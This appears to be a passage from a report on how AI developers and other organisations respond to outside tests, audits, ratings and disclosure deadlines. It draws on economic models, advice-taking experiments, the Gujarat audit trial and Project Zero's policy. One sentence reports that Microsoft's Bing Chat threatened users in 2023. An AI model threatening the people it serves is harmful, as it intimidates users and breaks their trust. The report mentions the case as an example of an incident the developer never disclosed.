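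Suppose that having a flag on file raises the developer's loss from 200 to 300 if it releases the model anyway and the flaw does harm. Releasing a flagged model then carries an expected loss of about 69, so the developer delays. Its expected loss with the test is 21.5 (17.5 from delays plus 4 from missed flaws), compared with 20 without it. The test is therefore worth −1.5 to the developer, which would pay to avoid it. Society is much better off if the test goes ahead, because the developer will act on a flag.

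The law can also penalise a company for avoiding knowledge. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can treat a company as knowing a fact if it was aware that the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) gives the example of a manager who tells a compliance team to run no new checks until the next scheduled audit. If the company is then found to have processed illegal transactions, its decision not to run a feasible check would arguably be evidence against it.

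If courts punished every untested flaw as severely as an ignored flag, the developer's expected loss without the test would rise to 30, and the test would be worth 8.5 to it. Courts probably would not go that far under the doctrine of wilful blindness, because a 10% chance of a flaw is hardly a high probability. A developer can therefore have a legal reason not to look further when its suspicion is vague, but it has a reason to test when its suspicion is strong. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues more broadly that commercial incentives may keep AI companies from researching or publicising findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. This argument about incentives does not show how often companies decline a test for these reasons.

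Liability can deter the assessors too. Brundage and colleagues observe that auditors have far less money than developers and might be sued by a company that disputes their findings. Auditors may then turn down the riskiest systems, where an independent opinion is most useful. Brundage and colleagues recommend a limited "safe harbour" that protects auditors who work in good faith, as long as someone is still liable for the harm.

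### Other costs, and certificates

Even a useful test may cost the developer more than it saves. With false alarms at 20%, the test in the example saves the developer 3, so the developer should refuse it if helping the assessors would cost more than 3 in staff time. The developer also has to allow for leaks of secrets and for damage to its reputation if a flag becomes public, since even a false alarm can reduce sales.

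A favourable result can also be valuable without changing the developer's decision. Suppose that in the original example a pass brings the developer 10 in extra sales. The test passes 65% of models, so it brings in 6.5 on average, even though the developer would release the model whatever the result. The developer can then commission the test, advertise a pass and ignore a flag. This works only if a flag stays private and customers don't penalise the developer for not advertising a result.

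Insurance can also reward an assessment. Koivula and Tlaie propose that insurers cut premiums for developers that undergo credible outside evaluation, though they concede that the global nature of AI risks makes this difficult. *Insuring the Fallback* models companies that keep staff able to take over from AI. It concludes that insurance attached to an audit is worth more to such a company than unaudited cover with the same limit and price, because clients learn more from the audited cover. But certificates have little commercial value to a developer with few customers to reassure. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise releasing products.

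Some people have proposed a stronger reward, a legal shield that limits a developer's liability if it submits to an audit. In the example, a shield that cut the developer's loss from 250 to 200 would reduce the value of acting on the test from 2.5 to 0. The developer would want the audit to get the shield, but would have no reason to act on the result. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad shield in return for a shallow audit.

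### Reading silence as bad news

Whether a developer can hide a bad result depends on what outsiders conclude from its silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that rational buyers should assume the worst. He imagined a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or make vague statements but cannot lie. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. So any seller with apples does better by giving the true number.

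In a process economists call unravelling, the seller with the best product discloses first, which lowers buyers' opinion of everyone who stays silent, so the next best seller discloses too, and so on down to the worst. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party, such as a salesman facing a customer or a company facing its regulator, chooses which facts to show a decision maker. The decision maker's best response is "extreme skepticism", and the interested party then does best to reveal everything.

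If this argument held for AI, developers would publish their bad test results without any law requiring it. But it holds only if disclosure costs nothing and outsiders can verify what the seller discloses. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. Many developers' claims about their safeguards are closer to the doctor's claim. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Grossman's customers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's decision maker can detect any withholding.

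In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) considered what happens without that last condition. Managers often withhold information that would change their company's share price, even when releasing it would not affect future earnings. Dye attributed this to investors being unable to tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report, which lets a company with bad news pass for one with no news.

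In an invented example, safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and half of all developers have been tested, but outsiders cannot tell which. The untested developers have no scores to publish and would average 50 if tested. Tested developers with low scores also stay silent, which lowers the average for all silent developers to about 41. A developer that scored 35 does better by saying nothing, because outsiders will assume its score is about 41, so developers publish only scores above that level. If nine in ten developers have been tested, the cut-off falls to about 24. It reaches zero only when everyone has been tested and everyone knows it.

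This gives outsiders a reason to want a public record of which tests have taken place, even if the results stay private. Dye showed in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that companies withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether there is anything to withhold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a contract that would let a developer block publication of an assessor's findings but would still require the developer to disclose the purpose and dates of the work, so readers would at least know that an assessment had taken place.

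Such a record would solve only part of the problem. A developer may block a report because it contains real security secrets. A seller whose test went badly can also stay silent and pass for one whose test was inconclusive, as *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes. And some readers may draw the opposite conclusion from the one Grossman expected. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that if developers disclose very little, people may take participation alone as evidence of good practice.

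*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) complicates Dye's result. It shows that disclosure costs prevent unravelling only if they are large enough to outweigh the benefit of disclosing. It also shows that if companies can make costly statements that nobody can verify, there is always an equilibrium, a stable pattern of behaviour, in which the market learns the truth. But there may be other equilibria in which companies disclose only part of what they know, and the mathematics does not determine which one a real market will reach.

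In real markets, sellers often stop well short of full disclosure. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reviews research on nutrition labels, in which makers of healthier food tended to label it voluntarily while makers of less healthy food often did not. Mandatory labels changed what people bought. AI developers can similarly advertise good benchmark scores and say little about limitations. Even a well-known failure doesn't always lead to disclosure. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft never published a report on the incident, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025).

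### Choosing a lenient certifier

A company that wants a certificate can often choose who issues it. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, studied owners of ideas and technologies who pick a certifier to persuade potential users. Certifiers differ in how much they favour the owner. A friendly one is more likely to approve, but its approval persuades users less. The owner therefore looks for the friendliest certifier whose approval will still convince users. The model predicts that owners of better products choose more lenient certifiers, because their users need less convincing.

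Suppose, for example, that customers will buy a certified model only if its chance of a flaw is below 7%. One certifier uses the earlier test, which catches 80% of flaws and flags 30% of sound models. A more lenient certifier uses a test that catches 50% of flaws and flags 10% of sound models.

| Chance of a flaw before testing | Lenient certifier: chance of a flaw after a pass | Strict certifier: chance of a flaw after a pass |
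|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 12.2% | 6.7% |

The developer whose model has a 10% chance of a flaw can use either certifier. It prefers the lenient one, which passes 86% of such models, while the strict one passes 65%. The developer whose model has a 20% chance of a flaw has to use the strict one. Customers know how lenient each certifier is, so neither choice misleads them.

Some evidence for the prediction comes from bodies that set technical standards. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found that owners of higher-quality standards tended to choose friendlier bodies. This is a correlation, and two of the three researchers had developed the theory.

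The model also gives reasons for caution about regulating the owner's choice. In Lerner and Tirole's earlier working paper, *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, regulation cannot improve on that choice for mildly attractive standards, and partial regulation makes society worse off for attractive ones. But this conclusion does not transfer easily to AI safety. The customers in the example who accept a 7% risk consider only their own losses, while much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, so a certifier strict enough for customers can still be much too lenient for everyone else. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) found that a standards body certifies effectively only if it gives users' interests enough weight. People harmed by a product they don't use would need similar weight.

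Customers also may not know how many certifiers a company tried. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, explain why certifiers may keep rejections secret. Sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection, and secrecy can increase a certifier's market power. A developer that failed a strict test could then take a lenient one and present the pass as its first attempt. As in Dye's problem, outsiders cannot tell that the first test took place.

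Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors. Koivula and Tlaie would take the choice away from developers by having AI companies pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. Each assessor could work with a company only for a set period. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest developers. Researchers have tried a similar way of assigning and paying auditors in an experiment with Indian factories.

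### Formal models of AI audits

Recent models of AI governance add more participants. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses a game in which users decide whether to trust an AI system, developers decide whether to pay the extra cost of making it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a "commentariat" of journalists and other outsiders who can investigate either developers or regulators. They are the closest equivalent in these models to uninvited assessors. When they investigate developers, they can act as "soft" regulation, since users may respond to what they report.

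The earlier work behind these games found that safe development required users to base their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were. A game cannot show whether real users do this. The games also give each participant only two options, so a developer either complies or does not. That leaves out most of the ways a company can respond to an assessment, such as fixing one fault and disputing another. Both papers also have language models play the roles, but their choices are weak evidence of what a company's board would do.

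More rigorous mathematics does not remove this difficulty. *The Two Genie Game* (2026), a model of AI governance based on audits, has computer-checked proofs and labels the results that still rest on an unproved hypothesis. The checking guarantees that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that developers weigh costs as the model assumes. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) says there is plenty of room for game theory in AI evaluation, but warns that any particular model is likely to omit something important and may mislead people who take it at face value.

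The invented example in this section has the same weakness, because it assumes that a developer estimates its losses, updates its beliefs correctly and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. It also treats the developer as one decision maker, although one manager may be blamed for a delay and another for an accident. An assessor can avoid some of these assumptions by asking the developer, before building the test, which result would make it delay the release. If no result would, a more sensitive test may not help, and the assessor would do better to reduce false alarms or find someone else who can act on the result.

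## Experiments on accepting outside advice and audits

A developer that ignores a test may have worked out that no result would change its plans. But people also neglect outside advice when using it would make them money, as psychologists have found with a method called the judge–adviser system. A participant, the "judge", answers a question, sees somebody else's answer and then answers again. The researchers calculate how far the judge moved:

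*Weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|*

The weight of advice is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it completely. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives the example of a judge who guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and learns that an adviser said 1830. If the judge changes the guess to 1885, it moves 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, a weight of about 0.27. When judge and adviser are equally well informed, a weight of 0.5 is best on average, because their errors partly cancel out. In this example, a weight of 0.5 gives a date between 1867 and 1868, and the canal opened in 1869.

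### How much people discount advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. Participants gave other people's estimates less weight than their own. They also formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and the way they revised those opinions suggests that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Yaniv later added that these participants could tell good advice from poor but discounted both.

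He repeated the experiment with 30 undergraduates, who estimated the dates of 15 historical events. The advice on each question came from another student, drawn at random from a pool of 50, and participants earned a small bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 participants averaged less than 0.5. The advice still made their answers more accurate, but by less than it could have.

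Participants discounted advice more heavily the more they knew about the subject and the further the advice was from their own opinion. Both findings are discouraging for outside assessors, because a developer usually knows its product better than an assessor does, and an alarming result is likely to be far from what the developer already believes. Discounting the result can be reasonable if the developer has better evidence, but it is a mistake if the developer's own evidence is merely easier to recall.

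Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) describe earlier research in which people gave roughly the same total weight to others' opinions whether they received two, four or eight. Their own experiments suggest that timing matters more, because people who saw others' opinions before forming their own used them with little bias. If this holds for companies, an outside assessor may have more influence before the company's safety team has reached a conclusion than after.

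*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people discounted advice less than Yaniv had found. People moved 37% of the way towards the advice when nothing they had been told about the adviser suggested it was good or bad. They moved 48% of the way, close to equal weighting, when the description suggested high quality, and 32% when it suggested low quality. Of the characteristics the meta-analysis examined, only this information about the adviser independently predicted the weight of advice.

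### Believing that an answer is one's own

Yaniv thought people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If so, assessors could prevent much of this discounting by explaining their reasoning. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested Yaniv's explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* by deceiving people about which answer was their own.

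In the first experiment, 99 Americans recruited online estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw their own answers again, along with what they believed were other participants' answers. For one country, the software showed an invented number as the participant's own answer and the participant's real answer as somebody else's. Seventy-six participants did not notice. On average, they gave their real answer a weight of only 0.39, so they relied more on the invented number they believed was their own.

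That was still more weight than they gave to genuine advice, which averaged 0.23. Trouche and colleagues suspected that the real answer seemed more plausible because participants had seen it before. Their next experiment, with 100 people, swapped a participant's answers for Japan and Russia so that both numbers were familiar. The weight of the disguised answer fell to 0.26, compared with 0.20 for genuine advice. Two smaller experiments, with 50 people each, produced similar results. In one of them, participants had to answer as quickly as possible, leaving little time to invent reasons, and they held to the supposed answer just as firmly.

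Reasons therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people are wary by default of what others tell them, because other people's interests may differ from theirs, but that trust or a good argument can overcome this wariness. If so, assessors who explain themselves well may still persuade some people. The analysis excluded participants who said they had noticed the switch (between 16% and 32% of each group), and they may have been more attentive than the rest.

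The results are encouraging for the decision analysts' idea of client ownership, since people favour an answer simply because they believe it is theirs, whether or not they produced it. This may help to explain why Akkermans and Vennix found projects with low attendance and high ownership. But the results are also worrying, because participants defended numbers that the software had made up, which suggests that people can feel ownership of a bad answer as easily as a good one.

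### Paid and free advice

Companies usually pay for the assessments they commission, but not for uninvited ones. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, tested whether payment alone makes people take advice more seriously. Her participants, mostly students, guessed the dates of events in American history and could win a small bonus for each accurate answer. They knew that the advice always came from someone no better informed than they were.

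In the first study, 73 students could accept or decline advice on two sets of 15 questions. The advice was free for one set and cost $4 for the other. Almost everyone took the free advice, and 56% bought the paid advice. Students gave the paid advice much more weight than the free advice. But buyers may have valued advice more to begin with, so Gino also compared the weight that buyers alone gave to each kind. It was about 0.4 for free advice and more than 0.7 for the advice they bought.

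She then removed the choice. In the second study, 88 people automatically received both sets of advice, and the experimenter deducted $4 for one of them. In the third, with 168 people, those who wanted advice agreed to let a coin toss decide whether they would pay for it. The price was $1 for half the participants and $2 for the rest.

| Study | How people got the advice | Weight of free advice | Weight of paid advice |
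|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They chose it, free or for $4 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 2 | Everyone received it, free and for $4 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 3, low price | They asked for it, and a coin decided whether they paid $1 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 3, high price | They asked for it, and a coin decided whether they paid $2 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Gino attributed the effect to the sunk-cost fallacy, people's tendency to let money they have already spent influence what they do next. People who have paid for advice use it to avoid feeling that they wasted the money. This would explain why they gave more weight to the more expensive advice. But sunk costs cannot explain why, among people who won the coin toss and paid nothing, those in the $2 group gave the advice more weight than those in the $1 group, though this difference was only marginally significant. Perhaps people who were willing to risk $2 wanted the advice more.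 The groups were also small, with between 13 and 23 people in each.

Paying for advice did not necessarily lead people to use it well. Since the advisers were no better informed than the judges, giving the advice a weight of 0.5 would have been best on average, and judges in the first study came closer to that weight with free advice than with paid advice. Buying advice was also a poor bargain, because each accurate answer earned 40 cents, so the $4 advice had to correct ten of the 15 answers to cover its cost.

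The experiments nearly compare commissioned with uncommissioned work, but they test the effect of paying for advice, not of asking for it. In the second study nobody asked for either set of advice, and in the other two everyone who received advice had agreed to it. Comparing the first two studies gives a rough estimate of the effect of choice. Free advice had a weight of 0.46 when people chose it and 0.42 when they did not, a small difference compared with the effect of payment. But the two studies used different people, and almost nobody in the first study turned the free advice down.

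Another reason for caution is that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025, after an investigation by its business school concluded that she had committed academic misconduct. She denies it, as Byrne (2025) reports in *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*. According to The Harvard Crimson, the investigative blog Data Colada alleged fraudulent data in one paper in 2021 and in three more in 2023. Gino co-authored the three later papers, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, and the one from 2021 also had co-authors. The 2008 study was therefore not among the four, because she wrote it alone. Many Co-Authors, a project that documents where the data in her papers came from, lists the study but has no statement from her about it.

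*Paying is believing* (Robalo and Sayag, 2018) supports Gino's finding with a separate design. Robalo and Sayag gave laboratory participants the same useful information about an uncertain situation, but varied whether they had to pay for it. Participants gave more weight to information they had paid for. This made their beliefs more extreme, and did not always bring their behaviour closer to the standard set by probability theory. Both studies therefore suggest that payment increases the influence of advice, but neither suggests that it improves the decision.

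### Algorithms that people have seen fail

Many outside assessors deliver a statistical model or an automated test instead of an opinion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied how people respond when they see such a model make mistakes. About 360 participants at an American university laboratory used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Some had first seen the model make practice forecasts and learned how far off it was.

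About two-thirds of participants who had not seen the model at work chose it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had. Yet across the studies that used this task, people's forecasts contained between 15% and 29% more error than the model's. Many participants rejected the model even after seeing it beat them. They lost confidence in the model when it made errors, but lost much less confidence in themselves when they made larger ones.

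In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. They asked participants to forecast students' scores on a standardised mathematics test, and told them that the model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentile points. When participants had to use the model unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use it. When they could change each forecast by up to 10 points, or change half of the forecasts as much as they liked, about three-quarters chose it. Participants who could make changes also earned more, because the slightly altered forecasts were still more accurate than unaided guesses.

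In another study, fewer than half of the participants accepted a model they could not alter, but about 70% accepted one whose forecasts they could move by only 2 points. People seemed to want some control but were fairly indifferent to how much. The directors in Phillips's product-safety case also accepted a decision tree once they could change its assumptions.

This suggests that an assessor could give a company some ownership of an evaluation, and lose very little independence, by letting it adjust its score by a few points and publishing both figures. Whether this would work with companies is still a guess, because a developer has an obvious interest in its own score, whereas a forecaster who moves a student's score by 2 points has no stake in that student looking good.

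People sometimes rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. For *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to estimate a stranger's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The weight of advice, which measures how far people moved from their first estimate towards the advice, was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professional forecasters, who were less accurate because they took less of the advice.

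The two sets of results contradict each other less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also chose the model when they had not seen its errors. *Watch Me Improve* (2021), an online experiment by Berger and colleagues, supports this reading. Participants relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know, but relied less on the algorithm once they had seen both make mistakes. The difference disappeared when the algorithm visibly improved with experience.

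An automated benchmark may therefore start with more credibility than a panel of reviewers but lose it faster when somebody finds an error. But an AI developer's engineers are more like the professionals in Logg and colleagues' study than like the general public, and those professionals were less receptive to algorithmic advice from the start.

### Closing the gap between manager and model

A manager may also reject a model because it represents the problem differently than he does. In *How Incorporating Feedback Mechanisms in a DSS Affects DSS Evaluations*, Kayande, De Bruyn and colleagues (2009) studied decision support systems (DSS), programs that recommend a course of action. They argued that such a program has to bring the user's thinking into line with its internal model, because users who cannot see the reasons for its recommendations feel unsure and may stop using it.

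One experiment tested two kinds of feedback for users of a program. One showed users how much better their results could be, and the other showed them what to change. Neither had much effect alone. Together they brought users' understanding of the problem closer to the one built into the program, and users whose understanding had shifted then rated the program more highly.

A benchmark score resembles the feedback about room for improvement, since it shows developers how far they fall short but not what to do about it. If the experiment's result applies to benchmarks, developers should find a score with specific corrections easier to accept than either alone. But the experiment measured how users rated the program, and a manager can rate a program highly without relying on it for any decision. The method also assumes that the program's model is worth copying. If the manager understands something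 that the model omits, bringing the manager's thinking closer to the model makes the decision worse. Little instead built the manager's judgement into the model.

Kawaguchi (2021) tried something like Little's approach with employees in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*. The workers chose which drinks to stock in a company's vending machines, with advice from an algorithm. They were more likely to follow the advice when the algorithm included their own sales forecasts among its inputs. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory game because the products, sales and jobs were real. However, the workers' employer wanted them to use the algorithm, and they had no reason to fear what it might reveal. An outside safety assessor could similarly ask a developer's staff to predict the results before a test, and report the predictions beside the scores.

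### The Gujarat audit trial

All of these experiments test whether people believe advice given in good faith. Audits raise the earlier question of whether the auditor reports the truth. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this question with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrialised state in western India.

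Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, much as Enron had, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient auditor. Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years, while the rest kept the old one.

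| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a fee that it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed fee |
| Checks on the auditor | No regular checks | Engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate |

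The repeat measurements, known as back-checks, also showed how misleading the old audits were. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates (fine particles and dust in the air), when the true figure was about 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where an auditor would put them if he wanted to pass a plant without attracting attention.

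When someone other than the plant assigned and paid auditors, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both the old and new systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not due to the new system attracting more honest people.

The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, a modest reduction. Most of it came from the largest polluters. They had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including plant closure, for extreme violations.

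The plants changed their behaviour without any of the conditions that helped in the advice experiments. They had no say in who assessed them, could not adjust the result, and had not paid for it directly. They probably did not feel that the audit was theirs, either. In terms of the earlier calculation, an honest audit increased a plant's expected loss from continuing to pollute. Payment seems to make a client more inclined to believe an adviser, but it also gives the client a way to influence what the adviser says.

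The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and back-checks began together and the reward for accuracy was added a year later. An AI company that copied only the central payment could not count on the same result.

Extra inspections alone did not significantly reduce average emissions in a companion experiment with the same regulator. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers describe arranging extra government inspections for a random group of plants. These plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the rules, but the regulator found no additional extreme polluters and imposed no additional costly penalties. The audit reform, by contrast, gave the regulator more truthful information about the plants it was most willing to punish.

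In 2015 the regulator acted on the audit trial by making random assignment of auditors part of its rules. It had helped run the trial, so the assessment of its system was invited, and it had seen the result in the plants it regulated.

### Individuals, companies and regulators

*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions in Behavioral and Organizational Research* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies, which fall into two separate bodies of work. Psychologists run laboratory experiments, which can establish causes but involve artificial decisions. Management researchers observe real decisions in organisations, where it is hard to separate the effect of advice from other influences.

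The tendency to discount outsiders probably carries over to companies, since individual people read the reports, but the exact weights participants gave to advice do not. Participants risked a few dollars at most on questions that had no bearing on their careers, and they could move part of the way towards the advice. A company deciding whether to delay a release often cannot compromise in this way. Its managers also have to persuade each other. A sceptical colleague might correct one manager's bias in favour of the company's own tests, or the group might share that bias and reinforce it.

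The Gujarat trial is better evidence about organisations because it measured the plants' emissions and not only their managers' beliefs. It supports independent selection and payment of auditors where a regulator reads the reports and can punish violations, but offers much less support for voluntary schemes in which nobody can impose a penalty. The back-checks also worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney. Repeating an evaluation of an AI model requires a second team with the same access to the same version, and the teams may still disagree about what a result means.

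The law required an audit of every plant in the trial, under both the old system and the new one. The experiment compared two kinds of mandatory audit, so it cannot show how a company would respond to a report it neither requested nor had to accept.

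## Follow-up studies of organisations assessed without asking

To study how organisations respond to unrequested assessments, researchers usually find some that an outsider has already rated, tested or reported on, and check what they did next. They cannot assign the assessments by lottery, as the Gujarat researchers did, so each study needs a fair comparison. The assessed organisation may have been about to change anyway. An organisation assessed in an unusually bad year will also tend to do better the next year regardless of the assessment, an effect known as regression to the mean.

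### Companies rated on their pollution

KLD Research & Analytics, an early American rating agency, graded companies on their social and environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible ones. The companies had not asked to be graded. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) followed several hundred of them and made use of a broad expansion of KLD's list, in which a company could receive its first rating without having done anything new to attract attention.

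Companies that received poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. Most of this difference came from companies in heavily regulated industries and companies that could improve cheaply. Both results fit a value-of-information calculation, since a bad rating is more likely to change a company's decision if the company has more to lose from a bad reputation or if improving would cost it less.

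KLD's expansion helps to explain why a company was rated, but not why it was rated poorly. A company that had a chemical spill in the year KLD assessed it would probably have polluted less the next year even without a rating, through regression to the mean. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) provide some evidence against this explanation. They compared the annual toxic emissions, in pounds, of companies that KLD added to its list between 2001 and 2004 with those of companies that stayed off it. Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters* reports that companies responded to being rated whether the rating was good or bad, whereas regression to the mean should make companies with good ratings look worse.

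Sharkey and Bromley also examined whether companies behave differently when KLD rates more of their peers. If they do, the ratings may have influenced unrated companies too, and a study that compares rated with unrated companies would underestimate the ratings' effect. Such a study could also overestimate it, because companies prominent enough for KLD to add may already have been under pressure from regulators and campaigners.

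*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a later study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that companies KLD rated favourably went on to perform worse. Perhaps managers took a good grade as a sign that they could spend less on the environment. The finding is hard to reconcile with Sharkey and Bromley's result, though the two studies cover different periods. It suggests that anyone judging a rating system, including a public scorecard of AI developers, should count the companies that do less after a good grade as well as those that improve after a bad one.

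### Law schools and their rankings

American law schools could not ignore U.S. News & World Report's annual rankings, but many put more effort into raising their rank than into improving the school. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* describes research by the sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland, who interviewed 137 law school administrators and faculty members. Most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank, and many spent heavily on these strategies.

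One tactic was to move applicants with weak entrance test scores into a part-time programme, because for years the U.S. News formula counted only the scores of full-time students. Some schools gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the employment rate that U.S. News used. Others sent glossy brochures to the academics who voted in its reputation survey.

Espeland and Sauder had no comparison group of similar unranked law schools, and administrators may blame rankings for decisions they made for other reasons. But some of the tactics are good evidence that the rankings caused them. A school that wanted only to teach better would have no reason to move its weaker applicants to the part-time programme. The move makes sense only as a response to the ranking formula, which left out part-time students until U.S. News changed it.

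The schools resented the rankings but responded to them. Espeland and Sauder (2009), in *Rating the Rankings*, explain that most educators criticise the methods but cannot ignore the rankings, because a change in rank affects applications, alumni's opinion of the school and employers' interest in its students. Sauder and Lancaster, in *Do Rankings Matter?*, found that rankings affected the admissions decisions of both applicants and schools. Refusing to cooperate did not help much. When Yale and Harvard stopped supplying data in 2022, U.S. News kept ranking them from public information, though it also changed its formula.

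A count of organisations that "responded" misses this kind of influence. Judged by how many decisions it affected, the U.S. News ranking was one of the most successful uninvited assessments ever made. Yet AAUP's *How law school rankings change legal education*, a review of Espeland and Sauder's book *Engines of Anxiety*, calls the picture "fairly grim". Sharkey and Bromley measured pounds of toxic emissions rather than the next KLD grade, which made it harder for companies to do well through presentation alone. Emissions figures can also be wrong, since American companies report their own, but an assessor learns more from a measure that the subject was not trying to improve to impress the assessor.

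### Private report, deadline, publication

People who find security flaws in other companies' software have argued for decades about how to get the flaws fixed. The vendor may do nothing if only it is told, but attackers can use a flaw that is made public before a fix exists. Many people who find flaws now tell the vendor in private and set a date on which they will publish.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has followed this method since 2014. From 2021 until November 2026 it worked as follows:

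1. Project Zero sent the vendor a detailed technical description of the flaw, with a deadline 90 days away.
2. From July 2025, it also published the vendor's name, the product and the deadline within about a week, but no technical details.
3. The vendor prepared a fix. If it missed the deadline but committed to releasing one within 14 days, Project Zero could wait.
4. If the vendor fixed the flaw in time, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix. If not, it published them at the deadline.

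If a vendor said it would not fix a flaw, Project Zero still published the details, along with its own assessment of the vendor's reply.

According to Google Project Zero's FAQ (2019, last updated 29 July 2025), vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline in time. Project Zero had published the other 95 without a fix. The rate since February 2015, when the 14-day extension began, was 96.9%.

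| Flaws since February 2015 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the 14-day extension | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |
| Total | 1,927 | 100% |

Subtracting these flaws from the lifetime total leaves 204 from before the extension, and Project Zero published 35 of those without a fix. Vendors therefore fixed about 83% of the earlier flaws and about 84.5% of the later ones within 90 days. Nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the extra fortnight. These figures omit flaws that vendors refused to fix, because Project Zero counted only reports it had marked "new" or "fixed".

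To show that deadlines work, Project Zero compares these results with its researchers' earlier experience. For more than a decade they had let vendors choose the timing, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. One vendor later responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product over a seven-year period, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But vendors were probably getting better at fixing flaws in those years anyway. Project Zero also sends unusually thorough reports and often suggests a repair, so a vendor might respond faster to it than to another outsider with the same deadline. Some of the gain may also come from vendors delaying other people's reports, because Project Zero understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline.

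Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang compared many more vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus. They estimated the chance that a vendor would release a fix for an unfixed flaw at any given moment, allowing for differences such as the flaw's severity. Public disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times.

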